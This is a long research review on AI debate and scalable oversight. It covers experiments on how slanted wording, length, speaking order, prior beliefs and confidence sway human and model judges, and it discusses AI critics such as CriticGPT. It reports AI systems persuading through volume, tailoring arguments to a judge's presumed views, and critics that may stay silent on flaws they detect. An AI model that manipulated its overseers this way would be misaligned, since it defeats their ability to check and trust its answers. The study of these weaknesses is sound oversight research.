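The effect may be less reliable than this suggests. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports that most attempts to reproduce it had failed by then. In the paper's two experiments, readers judged a neuroscience study sound when its result suited their beliefs and criticised the same study when the result did not.

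People can also enjoy an explanation without believing it. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several features that people like whether or not they make an explanation more accurate, including greater length, more causes and an empty label for the thing explained. A debate judge who is asked which answer is true could like one argument and vote for the other. Raters in RLHF are often asked only to choose the answer they like better, so they have less protection against the influence of these features.

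### Clarity as a signal to stop

None of these experiments explains why a satisfied reader would stop checking, but Nguyen (2021) offers a philosopher's account in *The Seductions of Clarity*. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough about a matter. He proposes that they go by how clear it feels, continuing if they are confused and moving on if it seems clear. This feeling is useful as a shortcut only if it is easier to get than real understanding, so people can feel that something is clear without understanding it.

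A manipulator can exploit this gap. Someone who understands a subject can see how its parts connect, explain new cases and pass the explanation on. A manipulator only has to produce the feelings that go with those abilities, for long enough that the listener stops investigating before finding the flaws. Nguyen compares the result to a Potemkin village, where facades are enough as long as nobody tries to enter the houses. He also thinks manipulators have an advantage because they can change the story to make it clearer, while an honest explainer has to stay faithful to the facts.

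People can be misled this way without anyone intending it. Nguyen's two main examples are conspiracy theories and the scores that institutions use to rank people or countries. He thinks officials often adopt scores for good administrative reasons. A score may then stay in use because people find it seductively simple. Training on human approval could work similarly, since it reinforces the answers raters liked, whatever their reasons.

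Nguyen cites an analysis by Reber and Unkelbach, who found that relying on fluency works well for people who meet more true claims than false ones, and better as the proportion of true claims rises. Judges lose that advantage in a debate because one of the two answers is false by design, so fluency is informative only if true answers are easier to put clearly. Nguyen adds that people can correct a bad shortcut when their mistakes are obvious, as when a bridge falls down, but not in areas such as morality or specialist science, where a layperson never sees the error.

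The philosopher J.D. Trout recommends largely ignoring the feeling that we understand an explanation and judging it by how well it predicts. Nguyen replies that this suits science, which can take generations, but not a person who must decide today. Raters with three minutes per answer must also decide quickly, so Nguyen's objection applies to them.

Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical investigation. If it is right, experimenters should find that judges who read a clearer argument ask fewer questions, open fewer sources or end the debate sooner, as well as voting differently. Judges must also be misled in other ways, because Wen and colleagues' programmers accepted more wrong programs after training had made the code harder to follow. The programmers fell back on tests that the programs passed.

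### The case that people are vigilant

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues expect humans to have ways of evaluating what others tell them, which they call *epistemic vigilance*. They reason that speakers' interests rarely match their audience's exactly, so people who believed whatever they heard would do badly. In the simplest form of vigilance, which *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* calls plausibility checking, people are more likely to reject a claim the more it conflicts with what they already believe. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* uses this to explain why people in experiments give other people's advice too little weight. Trust in the adviser or a good argument can overcome this reluctance.

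*In Trust We Trust* acknowledges that people are poor at spotting individual lies, but argues that they filter out bad testimony well enough to avoid exploitation, and that they are more careful when the stakes are high or the speaker may gain by deceiving them. Its main reason is that trust has survived and is widespread, which would be hard to explain if people trusted everyone.

A debate should prompt some of this vigilance, since the judge knows that one speaker is defending a false answer. A quarter of the crowdworkers in Parrish and colleagues' first experiment said they distrusted the arguments. But checking plausibility requires relevant beliefs, and a judge has none about an invented story or an unfamiliar field. The judge can then assess only the quality of the arguments, and both debaters are trying to make theirs look good. The inference from the survival of trust also depends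 on most speakers being honest, and it does not obviously extend to a system trained to win approval.

The two views therefore differ most about judges who have reason to be suspicious but know little that would help them check a claim. Liu and colleagues recruited roughly this kind of judge.

### Slanting one side of a detective debate

Liu and colleagues took four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, the one readers of the story had suspected most. In three speeches, each model described the case, argued for its accusation and replied to the other. The judges had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them. The researchers had told the debaters not to invent facts.

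Each story had one plain debate and sixteen slanted ones, for a total of 68. The slant took one of four forms: *anchoring* (a side kept returning to the framing in its opening), extra length, faulty reasoning, or jargon. Each form appeared equally often on the true side and the false side. The researchers recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. The other 369 each judged one debate and earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they named the culprit.

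On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the slanted side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

| Kind of slant | Shift towards the slanted side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Faulty reasoning | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single kind of slant had a statistically significant effect. About 75 judges saw each kind, roughly a third of the number needed to reliably detect a shift of this size. The experiment therefore can't show which kinds work or whether some work better than others.

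With a shift of 8.6 points, the slanted side won about 59% of the time, while the true side won about 52% of the time over all the debates. In these debates, a side gained more from being slanted than from being right, so training a model on the verdicts would have rewarded the slant more than finding the culprit. This is partly because the researchers chose the most suspicious-looking innocent person as the alternative. Judges had little evidence to decide on, so presentation could easily affect their verdicts.

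### Judges rarely noticed the slant

After giving their verdicts, judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Of those who had read a slanted debate, 55% said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the slanted side, and 11% correctly named the kind of slant. Being familiar with that kind of slant made no difference to whether a judge followed it.

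Judges who correctly identified the slanted side had voted for it less often than the other judges, 48% of the time compared with 63%. Spotting the slant may have turned them against that side, but they answered the question after voting, and someone who has just voted against a side may be more willing to call it biased. They identified the culprit about as accurately as the other judges, 52% of the time compared with 51%. This is unsurprising because the true side was slanted as often as the false one, so a judge who discounts slanted arguments will lose about as many correct verdicts as they gain.

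In Liu and colleagues' study, judges' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were slightly more likely to have followed the slant, though that trend was barely significant. In Khan and colleagues' debates, by contrast, discarding the less confident human verdicts raised accuracy. Those judges could rely on verified quotations, while Liu and colleagues' judges had only the debaters' accounts of the story.

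Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts in English, those who relied mainly on physical evidence named the culprit 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Most of that gap comes from a story about a stolen necklace, in which a woman's heels had marked the carpet. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Judges who cited physical evidence were also no less likely to side with the slanted debater. In slanted debates, they did so 69% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone who gave reasons.

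### Whether the title outruns the result

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues found that rewriting one side's speeches changed some human verdicts while the facts of the case stayed the same. This is a real weakness in any system that trains on such verdicts. But before concluding, as the title does, that it compromises debate, we would also want to know whether an opponent reduces the effect. The experiment could not show this, for two reasons.

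The study had no condition without an opponent, so it can't show whether debate reduced the effect of slanted speech. If the same speech had moved judges by 20 points when a lone consultant gave it, the 8.6-point shift would count in debate's favour.

The opponent also could not respond to the slant. When the researchers slanted one side, they generated new speeches for that side but kept the other side's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent's replies answered an argument that the judge never saw. A live opponent might have pointed out the fallacy, or said that a long speech contained only one relevant fact. Liu and colleagues write that presentation can sway people even when the opposing side has a chance to respond, but the opponents in their experiment had no chance to respond to the slanted speeches.

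Some of the 8.6 points could also come from selecting persuasive text rather than from the slant itself. The researchers tried each slanted debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the slanted side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. They did not screen the plain debates this way. A neutral rewrite chosen because it swayed a model might well sway people too, so a fairer comparison would put neutral rewrites through the same filter.

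The longer speeches contained an additional supporting reason, so a judge who preferred them may have been responding to content rather than wording. Jargon is the purest test of wording among the four slants, and its effect on its own is compatible with zero.

The plain debates contain another puzzle.

| Debate | Judges | Chose the side that spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| No slant | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker slanted | 148 | 66.9% |
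| Second speaker slanted | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two rows. Compared with the plain debates, the slant did not help first speakers, while second speakers' share of the verdicts rose from 29% to 50%. The analysis assumed that a slant helps either speaker equally (on the log-odds scale), which implies that about 61% of judges would choose the first speaker in the plain debates. The observed figure was 71%, just within the margin of error for only 72 judges. So the slant may help both speakers, or only one who is otherwise losing.

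Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fiction may be a poor guide to scientific debates, and that they told the models to use each style and did not study whether training would produce it. Training might never lead a model to use jargon on a judge, or a model might learn something far more effective than the four styles tested. The 8.6-point figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a trained debater could do. It is good evidence that people's verdicts can change for reasons unconnected with the facts, but much weaker evidence about debate as a protocol.

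### Persuasion by quantity

Length had the largest estimated effect in the detective debates, and a much bigger experiment suggests why it might matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. In the first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

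The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, these debaters made about 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

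Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to replies of similar length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of −1.7 to 1.6). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from supplying more information faster. They changed length and speed together, so it is not clear how much each contributed.

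In Michael and colleagues' study, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when a skilled human liar faced an opponent than when the liar argued alone. Results from debate experiments with human liars may not hold for current models, which could make many more claims for an opponent to answer. Most debate protocols already limit each side's words, which should reduce this problem but also restricts how much evidence the honest side can present.

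Hackenburg and colleagues measured policy opinions, which have no verified correct answer, so a person who changed their mind after hearing many relevant facts may have been informed rather than misled. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. In a later study, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

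### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues also report that judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates (75% and 32%). They attribute the gap to speaking order and say their design rules out other explanations, because the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two.

But each story kept the same order throughout, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. The true side spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories. Judges who explained their verdicts were right most often on these two, at 72% and 66%, compared with 51% and 29% on the other two. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that the two easiest stories were the two where the true side spoke first. Having 369 judges does not reduce that chance, because there were only four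 stories. Running each story in both orders would have separated the effect of order from differences between the stories. The slant does not have this problem, because the researchers applied it to both sides of every story.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite bias. Four models debated 145 questions that have no correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and a weaker model judged the debates. In sequential debates, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument before replying and also speaks last. The judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, by much more than chance would explain.

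The two findings can't both describe a general rule about order, and they may not concern the same effect, since one involves human judges and four stories and the other a single model judge and questions of opinion. However, a designer can guard against an order effect without knowing its direction. In a *simultaneous* debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's current speech, so the judge can read the speeches in either order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses this arrangement for 200 debates with swapped order, citing Carro and colleagues' work as the reason for avoiding sequential debate. The drawback is that each side must wait a round to answer a new point. Sequential debates can't be swapped because the second speaker's replies would come before the arguments they answer.

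### Arguing against one's own view

Carro and colleagues were mainly interested in what counts as lying in a debate. Most experiments count a model as lying when it defends the wrong answer, even if the model would have given that answer itself. Carro and colleagues instead asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its belief, and discarded questions on which any model changed its answer when the wording changed. They then compared debates in which a model argued for its belief with debates in which it argued against that belief.

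All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler possibility is that the models often won because the judge already shared their view. The judge picked the same position in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whoever argued for it, and the researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a large part. The judge was also a model, and models trained in similar ways probably share many opinions.

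The models also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, then let the model choose which side to defend. The models frequently switched to the side the judge supposedly favoured, but rarely switched without this description. (The actual judge was instructed to be objective.) In a real debate, a system that knows its judge's opinions could do the same, so it matters what debaters are told about the judge.

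A separate model, GPT-5-chat, then compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the beliefs of the model that wrote them. It consistently rated the arguments *against* a model's own view as clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence and examples. Yet these arguments lost more debates. Carro and colleagues speculate that arguing against a belief takes more effort and so produces more elaborate text, as lying does in people, but say it is unclear whether the comparison holds for AI systems. Because all the judges were models and the questions had no correct answers, the experiment cannot show whether people would respond in the same way. It does suggest a risk in scoring guides that reward clarity and supporting detail. On these questions, a rater who followed such a guide and agreed with GPT-5-chat would usually have rewarded the position that the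 debating model did not hold.

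## Testing judges with prior beliefs, alone and in panels

The judges in the hidden-story debates began almost undecided because the questions were about invented events. Most real supervisors will already have opinions about the subject, and a claim can seem plausible to them because it fits those opinions or because it comes from a model they know is usually right.

Relying on either kind of belief is reasonable up to a point. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer is right after the judge has seen some evidence:

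$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{evidence})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge should start at odds of 3 to 1 in favour of its answer. To reject the answer, the judge needs evidence that is more than three times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the evidence has to be more than nineteen times as likely. A sensible judge therefore needs stronger evidence to reject a wrong answer as the model improves.

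*Confirmation bias* is a mistake on top of this. People look for evidence that supports what they believe and give it too much weight, so the belief counts twice. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and overlook signs that it isn't.

### Trusting a model that is usually right

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered exam questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation bias* re-examines the transcripts and finds that people sent fewer messages when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered wrongly (5.6). They did best when they sent none. Many may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

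That strategy can beat both partners without any checking. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the others, and the model is right on 75% of both kinds. The person alone gets 70% right. Together they get

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.85.$$

The ten-point gain over the model comes entirely from what the person already knew. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, the gain shrinks to 0.4 points, and the person still accepts every wrong answer on unfamiliar questions. The transcripts fit this account but don't prove it, since people may also chat longer about questions they find hard.

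Two further experiments used questions that laypeople were unlikely to be able to answer, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on 75% of them. A judge who always agreed with it would score 75%.

| Experiment | Extra help for half the judges | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
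| 192 people, 4 questions each, chatting with GPT-3.5 | Arguments for both answers | 69% | 73% |
| 106 people, 48 questions each, researching GPT-4's answers online | Research questions written by the model | 74% | 73% |

Neither kind of help made a significant difference overall, and no group did better than blind agreement.

The extended version of *Confirmation bias* gives more detail about the first experiment. Each person had one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 people got it right. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from information they had drawn out of it. Those methods would fail against a model that is consistently wrong.

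Seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The arguments also made people less sure of the model's answer, which hurt their scores on the three-quarters of questions where the model was right. Their final probabilities had a worse Brier score than those of people who saw no arguments.

In the second experiment, people spent about 20 minutes researching each answer and were paid $17.50 a question. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Some said they had concluded that the AI was correct because they found nothing to contradict it.

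An unsuccessful search for errors justifies a little more confidence. Suppose a judge is 75% confident in an answer, and the research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise the judge's confidence to 79% (the odds go from 3 to 1 to $3/0.8 = 3.75$ to 1). The researchers attribute the rise in confidence they observed to confirmation bias, but they did not compare it with the rise that such a weak search would justify. They could do so by measuring how often the same research exposes known errors. It probably does so rarely, because experts thought that only 39% of the model's suggested research questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

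The experiments tested simple kinds of help with models from 2023, and neither included a multi-round debate. However, the researchers knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

### Judges with views on COVID-19

To study beliefs about the subject itself, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, either as two debaters or as one consultant randomly assigned the true or false answer. It was given sources to cite, and judges could ask questions. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

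| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |

The study's abstract describes the 15.2 and 4.7 points as improvements from debate, but they are gaps between debate and consultancy, and the 4.7 is not statistically significant. Debate itself added about seven points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because the consultant misled them more often. From the study's breakdown of the sessions, mainstream judges ended up accepting the consultant's answer 71% of the time when it was wrong, and sceptical judges 53%. Both groups accepted more than 80% of the consultant's correct answers. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic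 also distrust a confident adviser, but the experiment can't show this.

Mainstream judges started with the right answer and then gave it up in 22.9% of their consultancies and 8.6% of their debates. For sceptical judges, the pattern of changes did not differ reliably between the two protocols.

Strongly held wrong answers were harder to correct. Debate corrected 33% of judges who started out wrong with a confidence of 70 or more out of 100, compared with 62% of those who started out wrong with a confidence below 40. Judges' final confidence was more accurate after debate, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.231, compared with 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancy. Judges were still overconfident after debate, especially when their confidence was above 80%.

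The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views hardly predicted who would be right about a particular claim. Someone who believes masks work may still not know whether a cloth mask blocks fewer particles than a surgical one. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about judges whose beliefs lead them to the wrong answer.

### Model judges with assigned views

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims while playing people with the participants' demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these persona judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the assigned persona. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, and the human judges 70.1%. The researchers suggest that persona judges could help supervise frontier models.

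The higher accuracy doesn't mean that the personas reproduced human judgment. After debates, the personalised judges agreed 66% of the time with the people they imitated. Two judges who were right 78% and 70% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree on about 61% of two-choice questions anyway. A developer would learn little from these imitations about which claims would mislead a particular person. GPT-4o also wrote the arguments, so the judges and debaters probably shared much of their knowledge.

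### Ten unfamiliar topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used questions where a general belief did suggest an answer. The study analysed decisions from 507 people about ten scientific and technological topics, including mirror-image molecules, black-hole images and supersonic aircraft. Judges first said which of two general statements they believed, such as whether or not anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes such aircraft never existed is likely to choose the statement about exploratory research.

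Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for both statements in a debate, or for one of them as a consultant. Each speaker had three turns of up to 100 words. The debaters wrote each round simultaneously, and neither had access to a hidden text. Each person judged only one session, so an earlier debate on the same subject could not affect the verdict, as it could have in the COVID-19 experiment.

| | Consultancy (80 judges) | Debate (92 judges) |
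|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Started right and switched | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Started wrong and switched | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Mean confidence, before → after | 57 → 73 | 58 → 68 |

Consultants moved judges away from right answers about as often as from wrong ones. In debates, 35% of the judges who started wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who started right. This is the study's best evidence that debate favoured the truth, because judges who were just guessing again would have switched equally often whether they started right or wrong.

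The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so even random new guesses would have raised its accuracy. Two other groups also read debates and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

With debate, the accuracy of people with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, which was still too low to make them reliable. The accuracy of people with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests.

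Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The study suggests the benefit carried over, since final accuracy was almost the same as when the question did not change. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, and 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

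The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them. Some gold labels are debatable, such as the one for the statement that 3D printing has already enabled the fabrication of human organs. The debater on the false side also had to defend the same false general belief throughout, even if that meant denying that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. A debater free to choose its argument might have made a more plausible case.

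### Voting and discussion among people

The same study compared two ways of combining several judges' verdicts. One was voting, for which the researchers formed 72 groups of three after the experiments, using people who had read the same debate. In a *confidence-weighted* vote, each vote counts in proportion to the person's stated confidence. If two judges choose A with confidences of 40 and 45, and a third chooses B with 90, B wins by 90 to 85.

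| Method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote, same groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people, 127 judges | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models, 105 judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Weighted voting had the highest final accuracy, but it beat the simple majority by only two groups out of 72, the same margin as before the debate. Accuracy rose by 19.4 percentage points under both methods. There is little evidence here that weighting votes by confidence was worthwhile.

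When people discussed the debate with each other for 3 to 10 minutes, their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy did not change. When one person discussed the debate with two models, one arguing for each answer, accuracy rose by three points, which could easily be chance.

The figures don't show that voting beats discussion, because the voting rows measure how often groups were right, while the discussion rows measure how often individuals were right. A fairer test would compare each group's majority vote immediately before discussion with its majority vote immediately after.

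### When the judges are models

Debate helped model judges less consistently than it helped people. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies, though only the drop after consultancies was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, and that of three other proprietary models hardly changed. Most of these models could already give the correct answers, so a debate could add little information.

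The researchers also instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held the true belief, but lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with either belief, but reached only 20.2% with the false one. The instructions told models to answer from the assigned viewpoint, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction, so these results may not show how models treat beliefs acquired in training.

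Small open models were highly sensitive to the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, Gemma-3-4B was right in 68% of debates when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

In half of the panels, the researchers gave most judges a true belief, and in the other half they gave most judges a false one. Accuracy was therefore likely to stay near 50% unless the judges corrected one another. In *uniform* panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. In *mixed* panels, the judges were drawn from five models and had different demographic profiles.

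Uniform panels drifted towards the majority view whether it was right or wrong. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% of judges in the majority. The accuracy of seven-judge uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during discussion, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of mixed panels of seven rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

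Requiring three uniform judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers attribute the drop to conformity, but they counted any panel that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and the number of correct verdicts fell by 19, so these deadlocks could account for most of the drop. Sending deadlocked cases to another judge would avoid counting disagreement as error.

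The study also suggests that wrong positions may be more persuasive than right ones in uniform panels. In these panels, when there were three judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time, but the difference is not statistically significant. Mixed panels showed the opposite tendency. Because the models and the demographic profiles changed together, the experiment can't show which change made discussion useful.

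### When a panel helps

A majority vote is more accurate than the individual judges only when they are mostly right and make different mistakes, as the earlier calculation for seven judges showed. In the human groups where most members held a false general belief, the majority was right only 19% of the time before the debate and 42% after it. Adding people who share the belief would not fix this, so such a group needs evidence that changes its members' minds.

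Shared mistakes also limit how much a larger panel can add. If the verdicts of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry roughly as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, seven judges are worth about 2.5 independent judges, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. Going from three to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy in any of the model panels.

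Seven copies of one model are an extreme case, because they share training and probably most of their blind spots. People who differ in profession or outlook may make more varied mistakes. A developer can test this by giving candidate judges a few hundred questions with gold labels and counting how often they get the same questions wrong. Judges whose errors rarely coincide are more useful on the same panel, if each is accurate enough.

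Discussion can spread a fact that only one judge noticed, but it can also lead several judges to repeat the first confident mistake, so that their votes are no longer independent. The study cites work by Navajas and colleagues in which short discussions in small groups improved collective accuracy. If judges record private verdicts first, the developer can compare them with the verdicts given after discussion. If discussion mostly turns split votes into unanimous ones without making more of them right, the developer can drop the discussion and keep the vote.

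### Whether confident judges are more reliable

Weighting votes by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are right more often, as they were in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People who read debates on their own question, including those who later discussed them with other people, were right 61.3% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with confidence of at least 75 raised this to 74.0%, and a cutoff of 85 raised it to 75.0%. In the detective-story study, though, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

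Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The cutoff of 85 kept about 60 people, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. For the 107 confident detective-story judges, the margin is about 9 points.

Confidence may track what seems plausible to most people, in which case it indicates the truth only when the plausible answer is right. In the detective-story study, the wrong answer was always a tempting one. The model judges offer some support for this explanation, because they were more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief, whether those answers were right or wrong. Among judges given a true belief, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% to 89% of the time, compared with 10% to 37% among judges given a false belief.

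Anyone could make the same comparison for people without recruiting new participants, because the researchers have published their data. If confidence predicts accuracy only among people who began with a true general belief, filtering by confidence will fail on the questions where supervisors most need help. A new experiment could include equal numbers of questions that unaided judges usually get right and usually get wrong, then test how well confidence predicts accuracy in each half.

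Judges might also have recognised some of the real facts. A person who reads that Concorde carried passengers in 1976 may remember hearing about it, and that memory is evidence from outside the debate. The detective-story judges had no such memories. Experimenters could test whether verified quotations matter by running debates about the same stories with and without them. If they do, confidence should be a better guide when judges have the quotations, as it was in Khan and colleagues' debates.

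The wording of the debates may matter too, since the more confident detective-story judges were slightly more likely to have followed a slanted side. If slanted language makes people surer without informing them, adding it to one side of the supersonic-aircraft debates should weaken the link between confidence and accuracy there too. Testing slanted and neutral wording on both kinds of question would show whether wording or prior belief weakens that link more.

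Until someone runs these tests, a developer should not discard low-confidence verdicts or give confident judges extra votes based only on the average relationship between confidence and accuracy. Any confidence cutoff has to work on a labelled sample that includes questions where the common belief is false. Another reason for caution is that consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points while their accuracy fell slightly.

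## Giving judges the means to check a claim

A designer can help judges check a claim by giving them a list of suspected errors, evidence from a search engine, an answer whose steps they can follow, or a report of what happened to someone who acted on the answer. Unlike voting and confidence cutoffs, which only combine verdicts that judges have already reached, these aids give judges something new to check. But an AI system usually produces or selects them, so they can mislead judges too, as verified quotations can.

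### Critiques that point to an error

Finding a bug in a long program is hard, but if a critique names the faulty line and explains the failure, the reader only has to decide whether the critique is right. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) assume that checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw. They trained models at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. One summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that the setting was a video game. A reader could confirm this from the story's closing words, which name Minecraft.

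People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. In summaries that human writers had made deliberately misleading, they found the planted flaw 50% more often. However, they took about as many critiques from the model as unaided people found flaws in total, so they found only about half as many flaws themselves as unaided people did. The model may have already listed the flaws they would have found, or they may have stopped looking once they had a list.

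An AI critique that raises no serious objections is weak evidence that an answer is sound, because the critic may fail to mention a problem that it could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to detect them as models got larger.

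*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to programming. Training a critic on human ratings has the same weakness as any RLHF, because raters may reward a critique that merely sounds expert. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of that code, so they knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug.

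The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught substantially more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than the bug count, since style can affect preferences. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless.

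CriticGPT also invented bugs. Its search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and scored each one as

$$\text{score} = r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's rating, $n$ is the number of passages the critique highlights, and $\lambda$ is a bonus for each highlight. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also include more invented ones and trivial complaints.

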